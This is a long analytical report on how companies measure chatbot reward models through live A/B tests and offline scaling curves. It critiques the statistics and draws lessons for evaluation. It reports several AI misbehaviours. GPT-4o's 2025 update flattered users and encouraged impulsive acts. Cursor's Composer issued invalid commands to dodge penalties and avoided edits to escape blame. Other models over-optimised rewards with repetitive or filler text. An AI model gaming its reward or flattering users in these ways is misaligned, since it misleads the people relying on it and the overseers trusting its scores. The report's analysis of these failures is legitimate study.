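It is less clear how much the reward models contributed, because each test compared whole releases. These could differ in training data, training method, reward model and features such as the image generation that arrived with V9 and V10. Two of Meta's other tests each changed only one part of training. In one, two chatbots started from the same checkpoint and used the same data but different reinforcement-learning formulas, and the newer formula raised breadth by 1.52%. In the other, Meta changed only the training prompts, which had a much larger effect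 on depth. Neither test compared the same chatbot trained with and without a reward model.

### The failure of V12 and the 65% ceiling

In a product with millions of users, V12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%, but breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern of over-optimisation in simulation.

The fall is only just significant, and with sixteen intervals in the table, one that narrowly excludes zero could be due to chance. The lack of a gain is harder to dismiss, because V12's breadth lift was at most about 0.5%, whereas V14 and V11, which had the next two highest win rates, gained 8.8% and 4.5%.

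Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the user traffic used to train the reward model. They say reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply for which the reward model had little data and gave unreliable scores. The win rate on internal traffic supports this explanation. It dropped to 43.7%, meaning the reward model more often scored the old version higher on those prompts. They also mention excessive use of emoji, although their own figures show emoji in 16.7% of V12's replies, a smaller share than in V10's.

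After V12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also began treating a very high win rate, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning.

The table provides little support for the ceiling. Three versions exceeded 65% on user traffic, and two of them, V11 and V14, had the largest breadth gains. The researchers write that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but V14 reached 68.1%. A strictly enforced ceiling would have blocked Meta's best release for breadth. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 much better. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and less than 6 for every other version. But a single failure is not enough to set a threshold for either measure.

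Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the lift is 0.50 for breadth and 0.1 for depth. With so few versions, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Both are lower than the 0.95 for love reactions, for at least two likely reasons. Meta trained these chatbots to raise the same score it then used to judge them, and engagement over a week is a more distant outcome than a love reaction to a single reply.

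The reward model's scores had already overstated progress before the launch. From V2 to V7, the reward model rated each new version above the last 54% to 58% of the time, while human judges preferred the new version only 50% to 53% of the time.

### Why Meta does not train directly on user behaviour

Meta's nearest equivalent to Chai's main label is p(continue), its classifier's estimate of whether the user will write again. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that comparing versions by p(continue) or by the predicted probability of a thumbs-up mostly gave the same results as comparing them with their annotator-trained reward model. Both scores also trended upwards from V7 to V12, so they apparently did not indicate that V12 would fail.

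The team decided that such signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Two of its reasons are specific to the thumbs-up. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a classifier learns to favour long answers over questions. They also tend to give one at the end of a chat, when flattery is common.

The other two apply to p(continue) as well. The share of positive labels differs greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier can do well by detecting the activity rather than the quality of the reply. Like a classifier trained on Chai's labels, it can also rely on how well the conversation was already going. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a more general problem with labels taken from behaviour. They contain no definite negatives,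 because a user who stops responding may still have loved the reply.

These objections are less serious for Chai's method than they first appear. The activity and the earlier conversation are the same for every draft, so they can't by themselves favour one draft over another. Meta's warning concerns reinforcement learning, which can keep pushing a chatbot towards replies that the classifier misjudges. Meta still used p(continue) and the thumbs-up as extra scores for choosing which replies to train on, which is much closer to what Chai does.

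Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, found a similar difference. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, from gaining an insight to returning within days, and combined 26 of them into one reward. They tested it on simulated conversations. Using the reward to choose among draft replies raised predicted retention, with no statistically significant change in signs of distress. Reinforcement learning on the same reward lengthened the average reply from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and the simulated users agreed less and disengaged more.

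Choosing among drafts was unsafe with some rewards, however. Choosing with a reward for user agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted retention, mostly by favoring agreeable replies, and users wrote shorter messages. One retraining method scored well on predicted retention even though the chatbot's replies had collapsed into a repeated filler word, so a company that checked only that score would have approved it.

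### Advertising text and coding tools

Meta's advertising test isolates the effect of a learned reward better than any of its chatbot tests. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that writes several variations of their ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to further train the language model behind a version of this tool. The control group used the same model without this further training.

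The researchers trained on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. This keeps the picture and the target audience from influencing the label, much as an annotator's side-by-side comparison does. They also tried training on the click rates of single ads, which is closer to Chai's method, but that model ranked similar texts less well. Han and colleagues got a more encouraging result for single labels when they split a public set of annotators' paired choices into separate replies marked good or bad, and lost only 3% in accuracy. But those labels came from people who had seen both replies, so they lacked the biases of live behaviour.

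Even with paired data, the ad reward model picked the better of two texts only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still useful in a ten-week trial in early 2024, when Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to the two models. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The p-value is 0.03 and the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the true gain could be negligible or about twice the estimate.

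The estimate depends on the analysis. Dividing all clicks by all views gives 3.04% for the control group and 3.44% for the test group, a lift of 13%. Jiang and colleagues chose as their main result the 6.7% from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate and other traits. They were similarly cautious about the error, reporting a standard error that allows for big differences between advertisers and is four times as large as the one from another of their regressions.

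Part of the lift could come from having more texts to choose from rather than from better writing. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of ads, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. Training also led to over-optimisation, with the reward rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers used a second reward model and a small round of human ratings to help choose a checkpoint.

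Reports from coding tools contain much less detail. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' reactions into rewards for its Composer model and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test in which 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no sample size, test length or margin of error. Composer also became 10.3% faster, which might please users even if its edits were no better.

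The same post gives more detail about failures. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a penalty on a hard task by issuing one. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward.

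GitHub trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in Copilot against a grader, a large reasoning model with written criteria, instead of a model trained on user behaviour. It reports three A/B tests, again without margins of error:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
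| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept. If so, programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total with the November release, even though it had the best acceptance rate. That may well be an improvement, since users had complained of too many suggestions, but a tool can raise its acceptance rate just by withholding weaker suggestions. Nearly thirty candidate models failed to beat the May release before GitHub found one that did.

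GitHub had already seen the opposite problem in ordinary code completion, where optimising for acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to its post *The road to better completions*. An early attempt at reinforcement learning then overcorrected and filled the code with comments.

The social platform RedNote tried to prevent such problems by multiplying the score for usefulness by a score for accuracy, basic quality and format (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*). An engaging but invented answer therefore gets very little reward. In a live test of RedNote's AI search, the model raised the rate of "valid consumption" by 1.03% and cut repeat searches by 2.81%.

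### Evidence on the shape of the gains

None of these live tests establishes a log-linear law, because none measured the gain at several amounts of reward data or several numbers of drafts. The love-reaction test comes nearest because it compared three weights on the reward, though a weight is neither data nor sampling. Its lifts of 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3 are almost proportional to the weight, but the interval around the 9.7% figure is so wide that many other curves would fit.

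The eight lifts CharacterFlywheel reports can't be used as points on a data curve either. Nie and colleagues kept adding training data, but the depth lifts from V11 to V15 were 18.2%, −2.9%, 19.4%, 11.2% and 5.0%, each measured against a different predecessor.

Their test of training prompts suggests that the number of rows would be an incomplete measure anyway. They trained the same chatbot once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from older versions. The fresh prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. These prompts were used for reinforcement learning, not as labels for a reward model. But if freshness matters as much for labels, a company that collects more data over time will have trouble separating the effects of quantity and recency.

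Only Slingshot AI reports a sampling curve, and it comes from simulated users. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of drafts from 2 to 64, with 1,500 conversations at each setting. The chosen draft's advantage on the model's own score rose linearly with the number of doublings. A separate model predicted retention from the finished conversations. Predicted retention rose by 1.00 percentage point with 2 drafts and 3.74 points with 64, and the researchers found no plateau.

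The first doubling, from one draft to two, added 1.00 point, and the next five added an average of 0.55 each. The straight line therefore fits the proxy reward better than it fits predicted retention. The drop in gains after the first doubling resembles the one in Chai's tests.

The separate model is a stand-in for real users. In comparisons where both the simulation and the live product showed a significant change, the change was in the same direction 86% of the time. Retention did improve in Slingshot's own live test, but that test used a chatbot retrained on the preferred replies. The chatbot generated only one draft per message, because generating several complete drafts would have been too slow for a voice service.

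## What can distort an A/B test of a chatbot

The most reliable results in the companies' reports come from A/B tests. Random assignment ensures only that a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the change the company made. That change may have worked through a side effect, such as slower replies. The company may also have compared averages over groups that were no longer alike, understated its margin of error, or measured something that matters little to users.

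Random assignment can fail, and the simplest check is to count the users in each group. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Power Analysis is Essential* for a marketing study that compared online ads with rounded and angular shapes. The split was meant to be even, but the rounded ads received 65,495 impressions and the angular ones 83,331. A fair split would produce a gap that large about once in 10^460 attempts. The advertising platform had been choosing who saw which ad, so the groups differed from the start. A chatbot test can fail in a similar way if one version crashes before the app records the session. Irvine and colleagues give only the minimum size of Chai's groups, so outsiders can't check the split.

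### Longer chats and returning users

Besides the retention lifts given earlier, Chai's 30-day test recorded conversation length and regeneration for the same groups of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Lift in MCL | Change in share of replies regenerated | Lift in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
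| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most was the worst for retention. Predicting regeneration raised retention by 12.6 points more than predicting continuation did. Both lifts are measured against the same control group, so the standard error of that gap is about 4 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The combined label's further lead of 5.6 points could easily be chance.

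The two metrics could diverge. Ending a reply with a question can prolong the current conversation without giving the user a reason to return the next day, while a user who regenerates a reply clearly disliked it.

This matters for the data curve, because Chai plotted it in MCL and used the continuation label. In the 30-day test, each one-point gain in MCL came with a retention gain of half a point under that label and nearly seven points under the regeneration label. Because the ratio between the two metrics varies, a log-linear curve for MCL does not imply a log-linear curve for retention. Chai's procedure would also tend to miss this difference, since it normally tested a reward model for retention only after the model had set a new MCL record. A model that raised MCL by 3.6% would have been unlikely to qualify.

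Companies rely on such proxies because the metrics they care about respond weakly. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) reports that many experiments fail to move a company's main metric significantly, partly because the metric is insensitive. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026), Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues ran eight tests of common website changes with a median of 2.4 million users. They still could not measure effects on revenue within a practical time and had to use clicks and similar signals instead.

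Chai's printed errors show how coarse its retention test was. If a share p of n users stays, its relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pn)). For the ratio of two groups with similar retention, the error is about

√(2(1 − p)/(pn)).

Setting this to 4.5% with n = 10,000 gives a retention rate of about 9%. But the formula leaves out the lift itself, and the error on a lift grows with the ratio between the groups. Allowing for that gives about 12%, as estimated earlier.

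Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of users each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric. At 12% retention, σ² is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106, so groups of 10,000 can reliably detect only lifts of about 11% or more. Suppose that half a point of retention per point of MCL held along the whole data curve. Ten times more data would then raise retention by about 6%, and Chai would need 34,000 users per group to detect it. Comparing 1 million rows with 48 million would be easier, because the expected lift is about 10% and 12,000 users per group would do. Chai's published test was nearly that large, so it could have checked whether more data improves retention at all.

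### Slower replies and bundled features

Generating more drafts of each reply can make a chatbot slower as well as better. When Irvine and colleagues artificially delayed replies, mean conversation length fell by 3.01% with a one-second delay and 6.10% with a two-second delay. Doubling the number of drafts added about 6.7 points, so an extra delay of a little over two seconds would cancel the gain.

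Delay can also change the shape of the sampling curve. Suppose each additional draft delays the reply by 0.05 seconds. Going from 4 drafts to 16 would add 0.6 seconds and reduce MCL by about 2 points. Going from 16 to 64 would add 2.4 seconds and reduce MCL by about 7 points, more than half of what two more doublings should add. The measured curve would bend downwards even if the quality of the chosen replies kept rising in a straight line. To separate the two effects, a company can make every group wait as long as the slowest one, or at least report the delay in each group. Microsoft similarly monitors page loading time as a "guardrail", a metric that a new feature must not seriously harm. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe this practice in *A Dirty Dozen*, a catalogue of twelve ways Microsoft's teams misread their own experiments.

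Bundling several changes into one release is a more visible problem, because the company knows it has done so. In V9, Meta's character chatbots began to generate images when users asked for them, and Nie and colleagues credit this with a 1.7% lift in breadth. In V10, the chatbots began to send pictures unprompted. The researchers call this the main driver of a further 2.1% lift, "alongside other improvements". These figures are the entire breadth lifts of the two releases, so an outsider can't also count them as evidence for a better reward model. A four-group test of the old and new chatbots, each with and without pictures, would have separated the causes.

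### Averages over a changing group

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start of an A/B test. If the company later drops some users because of what they did during the test, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

Meta's depth metric carries this risk because it divides total engagement by the number of users who engaged at all during the week. In the following invented example, the new version annoys one occasional user into leaving and changes nothing for anyone else:

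| User | Old version: active days | Old version: messages | New version: active days | New version: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Depth rises 31%, from 120/4 = 30 messages to 118/3 = 39.3, because it now averages over three users instead of four, though nobody chats more. Breadth, which averages over all four users, falls from 50% of days to 46%. Messages per assigned user fall from 30 to 29.5.

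Meta reports both breadth and depth, which gives some protection against this distortion. V13 raised depth by 19.4%. Losing light users could explain that whole gain only if V13 had driven away at least 16% of the people who engaged. Breadth rose by 2.1% in that test, so this explanation is very unlikely. A simpler safeguard is to report engagement per assigned user, including those who never opened the app.

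The same problem arises when a company looks for effects in subgroups. In a test of a new ranking algorithm for Bing, Dmitriev and colleagues split users by whether they had seen a certain kind of extra link. Sessions per user rose significantly in both subgroups but not overall. The algorithm had moved some people from the group that saw the links to the group that did not. These people were less active than the average user in the group they left and more active than the average user in the group they joined, so both averages rose without any change in behaviour. A company can avoid this by splitting users only on facts it recorded before the test, such as their country or the date they joined.

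MCL has a related weakness, because it is an average per session and the chatbot can change the number of sessions. If a user has one chat of 20 messages a day and a better chatbot brings them back for a second chat of 6 messages, they send 30% more messages, but their mean conversation length drops from 20 to 13. This may partly explain why the regeneration label raised retention so much and MCL so little. Microsoft saw a similar effect on its MSN homepage, where the average loading time rose by 8.32% after a change that opened links in a new tab. Users no longer needed the back button, so the test group had 7.8% fewer page loads, and the missing ones were the fast reloads. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator of such a ratio separately. For a chatbot, that means reporting messages per user and sessions per user alongside MCL.

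Filters for extreme values can remove the effect a company is looking for. When MSN lengthened a slide show from 12 pictures to 16, engagement appeared to fall because some people clicked through so many slides that the software classified them as bots and deleted them. Once the team adjusted the filter, the result was a large gain. Chai's exclusion of chats over 100 messages carries the same risk. Chai could instead count each of those chats as 100 messages, which would keep the average stable without discarding the most engaged users, and report how many it had cut short in each group. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, which produced a spike at 70 in the distribution of chat lengths. No reward model could lengthen those chats, so MCL may understate the gain among keen users who don't pay.

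### Repeat visitors, short tests and early stopping

Like Meta in its test of love reactions, Chai assigns users to groups but measures something that one user can produce many times, in this case sessions. If each user has m sessions and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each user has four sessions with a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.9 times what it would be for independent sessions, so a standard error of 1.4 points should be 1.9 points. Chai's reported standard errors are close to what 20,000 independent sessions per group would give if the standard deviation of session length were slightly above the mean. That is plausible for such skewed data, so Chai may well have treated sessions as independent. With the correlation assumed here, the slope of the data curve would be 11.4 ± 1.3 instead of 11.4 ± 0.95. The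 slope would still be far from zero, but a bend in the curve would be even harder to detect.

To correct this, Kohavi and colleagues point to the delta method, which estimates the error of a ratio such as messages per session from each user's totals. Retention doesn't need this correction because each user counts once.

Short tests can exaggerate a benefit that wears off, which experimenters call a novelty effect. Microsoft tried a one-time prompt in its Edge browser that invited people to add a favourite site, and clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07% over four weeks. When Dmitriev and colleagues separated the visit on which people saw the prompt from later visits, they found no significant effect on the later ones. Short tests can also understate a benefit that grows, as when a recommendation system improves while it learns about its users. Experimenters usually address both problems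 by plotting the effect day by day and running the test for longer. Microsoft recommends testing changes to Bing for at least a week with a tenth of users. Meta's seven-day tests roughly match this, but Chai's 12-hour tests do not.

Chai's lifts in MCL were smaller in its 30-day test than in its short tests. In the short tests, reward models trained on 12 million rows raised MCL by 50.9% with the continuation label, by 20.6% with the regeneration label, and by 28% and 37% in two tests of the combined label. Over 30 days, the corresponding lifts were 23.6%, 3.6% and 16.8%. The comparison is not clean, because some of the reward models differed in size and the 30-day test included only new users, whose average also shifts as people leave. But the lift was smaller for all three labels, so a lift measured in half a day may not persist for a month. The results for retention are more encouraging,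 because that lift kept growing until day 30.

Checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. If a new version makes no difference, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will show a significant effect 5% of the time. Someone who checks at five evenly spaced moments and stops at the first significant result will see one about 14% of the time. Dmitriev and colleagues call this a very common mistake, and advise teams to decide only at a date fixed in advance or to use statistics designed for continuous monitoring. Chai extended tests that had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions, but that rule depends on the amount of data, not on which version is winning, so it should do little harm.

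### The winner's curse

A company that follows up only its successes will tend to overestimate them, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a new reward model really raises retention by 5%, and the test has a standard error of 4.5 points. The result is significant only if the estimate exceeds 8.8%, which happens about one time in five. The average estimate in those significant tests is 11%, more than twice the true increase.

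Small tests of a design change can show much larger effects than large ones. Marketing researchers studying rounded shapes ran a properly randomised website test with 919 visits and found that rounding raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues tested the same idea on three sites with 1.9 to 2.9 million users each and measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The wider project by Vermeer and colleagues found smaller effects than previously claimed in all eight of its tests. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was in the opposite direction.

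Low power also makes it more likely that a significant result is entirely false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate the share of significant improvements that are false positives as

(α/2)π / ((α/2)π + power × (1 − π)),

where α is the significance threshold, usually 0.05, and π is the share of tested ideas that have no effect. If one idea in ten works and the test has 80% power, 22% of the apparent successes are false. At 20% power, as in the retention example, the share is 53%. Their own example is a web page that supposedly raised sales or sign-ups by 337%, on the strength of 12 successes among 75 visitors against 3 among 82. They put the power at about 3% and the chance of a false positive at 63%, even on a generous assumption about how often new ideas work.

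The standard protection is to run the winning test again. The Bing team does this whenever a key metric improves. In one case, an improvement with a p-value of 0.029 disappeared when the team repeated the test with twice as many users.

Chai's lifts would be suspiciously large for an ordinary website, where lifts are typically under 1% and rarely more than 2% or 3%, according to Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of experiments. But those experiments mostly changed details of a page, whereas a reward model can change every reply a user reads. Chai's main lifts are also many times larger than their errors, so the winner's curse is unlikely to have inflated them much. When Chai retested its combined reward model, the lift grew instead of shrinking. The retention test also used fresh users, so choosing candidates by their MCL did not inflate the retention estimates.

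This concern is greater now that Chai tests at least 100 models a week. Even if none were better than the current model, two or three would appear significantly better at the usual threshold.

*Overcoming the winner's curse* shows that if a company launches features when their estimates look good, adding up those estimates overstates the combined effect, and that the bias is worse when the tests have little power. Multiplying the breadth lifts of Meta's eight releases gives a total of 21%. That total includes the disappointing releases, so it should be less biased than one based only on winners. It would be better to measure the total directly, which Meta could do by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for the whole period.

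### When users like a worse chatbot

An A/B test can avoid all these errors and still mislead, because more activity does not always mean a better product. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a change to the MSN homepage that replaced a link to Outlook's website with a button that opened a mail program. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the item next to it rose by 27%. The team concluded that people were confused and kept clicking, hoping to reach the old page, and stopped the test early. A chatbot that misunderstands people can similarly get extra messages from users trying to correct it.

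OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a chatbot that passed A/B tests it should have failed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

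The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing changes separately does not replace testing them together. The company's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and went with the positive results from users.

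The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four OpenAI employees who said that users in the A/B tests preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that, before the launch, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

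Neither account suggests that the test was statistically wrong. Users probably liked the flattery, at least for a while, but OpenAI did not measure how the flattery affected them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Small tests are also poor at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a group of 10,000. If a new version doubled the number to fourteen, the difference would be only one and a half standard errors, even if the company could identify every case. Users' average satisfaction would barely change.

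Heavy use of a chatbot may be a warning sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month, and that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study can't show that chatting harmed them, because people chose how much to chat and lonely people may chat more. Either way, the finding is a reason to doubt that a long conversation indicates a satisfied user.

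### Behaviour at scale against small panels

The companies make the serious counterargument that what millions of people do is better evidence than what a few annotators think. Cost aside, Irvine and colleagues argue that human ratings are subjective and that annotators struggle to judge how engaging a reply is. On this view, users who enjoy a chatbot show it by talking longer and coming back. OpenAI defends tracking return visits on similar grounds, and its spokesperson said they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

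Meta's data support part of this. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and used their choices to train and test reward models. When tested against one randomly chosen annotator, a reward model was 59.0% accurate both before and after training on pairs where all three had agreed. When it was tested only on pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A single annotator's choice was too noisy to show the improvement. A small panel could easily miss a real gain that an A/B test would find.

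A larger sample reduces only random error. Testing on ten million users instead of ten thousand lets a company estimate average conversation length more precisely, but that average still measures only the number of messages. Annotators can judge things that users' behaviour doesn't show, such as whether a reply was true or whether it flattered the user. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong by using the model themselves, before any large sample existed.

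That does not make testers' impressions reliable in general. The doubters were right in April 2025, but OpenAI has not published how often similar doubts turned out to be unfounded. Meta's V12 failed in the opposite way. It scored very well with a reward model built mainly on annotators' choices but had little effect on live users. An A/B test is the better evidence that a reward model makes people chat more or return more often. To claim that the reward model makes the chatbot better, a company also needs testers' impressions, and a bad result from either the test or the testers should be able to stop a release.

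OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests look good, and it has added tests for sycophancy. But the commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

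## Companies' offline scaling curves

Live tests of reward models are slow and noisy, so most published scaling curves involve no users. Developers hold back some labelled data, train the reward model on growing amounts of the rest, and plot how well it predicts the held-back labels. With 10,000 held-back pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is under half a percentage point, and the test is easy to repeat. Offline curves can therefore cover a wider range than Chai's live tests, with less noise. But they measure how well a reward model predicts labels, while companies want to know what happens when they use it to choose replies or train a chatbot.

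OpenAI drew one of the first such curves in its 2020 paper on learning to summarise from human feedback. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling its parameters raised it by about 1.8%. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found that data helped more than size for a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Accuracy rose by about 1.8% per doubling of comparisons and only 0.4% per doubling of parameters, though the trend for parameters was noisier. Their final reward models trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Anthropic described roughly log-linear trends in both data and model size in its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta found that accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data it used.

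Chai's log-linear claim was consistent with what larger laboratories were reporting. But the two OpenAI papers reach different conclusions about whether data or parameters matter more, so Chai's finding that data helped "more than twice" as much is unlikely to be a general rule.

### What the vertical axis measures

A scaling curve for a reward model can show its loss, its accuracy, the quality of the replies it picks, or the quality of a chatbot trained on its scores. Any of these can improve without the others.

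Loss depends on the size of the gap between two replies' scores as well as on which reply scores higher. Suppose a reward model puts 80% of pairs in the right order, always with a gap of 0.1 between the two scores. Its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.66. If further training widens every gap to 1, the loss falls 23%, to 0.51. No pair has changed order, so the accuracy is still 80% and best-of-N would select the same replies.

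Accuracy counts every pair equally, while best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking. Take four drafts whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D:

| Reward model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | Draft the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 (83%) | B, the second best |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 (50%) | A, the best |

The model with lower accuracy makes the better choice. On real data the two measures usually correlate, but a gain in accuracy that comes from sorting bad drafts more correctly does not help the user.

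Reinforcement learning adds a further complication because it depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a chatbot extremely slowly if it gives the chatbot's likely replies nearly equal scores. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it picks the highest-scoring draft, however small its lead. Accuracy should therefore be a somewhat better guide for a company like Chai, which selects among drafts, than for one that retrains its chatbot.

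### Fifteen million forum votes

The widest data curve comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and labelled the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million such pairs, and followed the loss on 12 test sets from elsewhere:

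| Type of test | What the model must recognise | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Well-written replies that contain an error or miss the question | Fell as a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Correct answers in maths, code and factual questions | Fell on all six sets for the 72B model, fell weakly on some and rose on others for 7B, no progress for 1.5B |
| Subjective | Replies that people or GPT-4 preferred | Soon levelled off or rose, at every model size |

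The subjective tests are the closest to what a companion chatbot needs, and they are the ones on which more data did not help.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter answer had won. As the data grew, accuracy on the first group hardly changed, while accuracy on the second rose logarithmically. Much of the improvement on forum data therefore came from the model unlearning a preference for long answers. These gains must end once that preference is gone. They can also lower the model's scores on tests where the human judges like long, heavily formatted replies.

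Correcting for length and formatting made the 72B model look better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but neither model improved with more data. The correction rescaled the scores to suit each test, so simple overconfidence probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test judges disagree in other ways too.

That suspicion limits how far the result applies to Chai. A forum vote on a programming answer is very different from a user's decision to keep chatting with a fictional character. Chai trained and tested its reward models on its own users, and WorldPM's accuracy on its own kind of data also kept rising. The flat subjective curves are consistent with Chai's, and they are evidence that a reward model can keep getting better at predicting one group's choices without getting better at predicting another's.

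The choice of forum mattered more than most increases in the amount of data. Before the main run, the team trained separate 7B models on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RMB, a public preference benchmark, the Reddit model scored 59.5%, the Quora model 66.1% and the StackExchange model 76.7%. At Nakano and colleagues' rate of 1.8 points per doubling, closing the gap between Reddit and StackExchange would take almost ten doublings, or about 750 times as much data.

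Wang and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N, choosing among 256 replies from a smaller Qwen chatbot. AI judges scored the chosen replies on two benchmarks. With the 72B reward model, results on AlpacaEval peaked at 0.6 million training pairs, while results on Arena-Hard improved until 10 million. The researchers think the judges' instructions explain the difference, because Arena-Hard asks for concise answers and AlpacaEval does not. The reward model's direct scores on three preference tests levelled off at around 3 million pairs. A company could truthfully report that this reward model saturated at 4% of the data or that it improved through most of the training run, depending on which test it chose.

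The forum data did help as a first stage of training, especially when other data were scarce. When the team then trained the 72B model on about 7,000 annotated comparisons, the forum stage raised its accuracy on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons in the second stage, the forum stage raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

The 72B model's training loss fell smoothly with the logarithm of the data until about 12.6 million pairs, when it suddenly dropped. Wang and colleagues believe the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. A line fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolation.

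### A power law from five models

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University that works around the shortage of human labels. It first trains a reward model to recognise whether two replies came from the same chatbot, which requires no annotators because the developers generate the replies themselves. A short second stage uses human rankings. The trained model then scores a new reply higher the more closely it matches a reference reply.

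The team trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted power laws to the loss on held-back data:

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425), with R² = 0.989,

loss = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342), with R² = 0.991,

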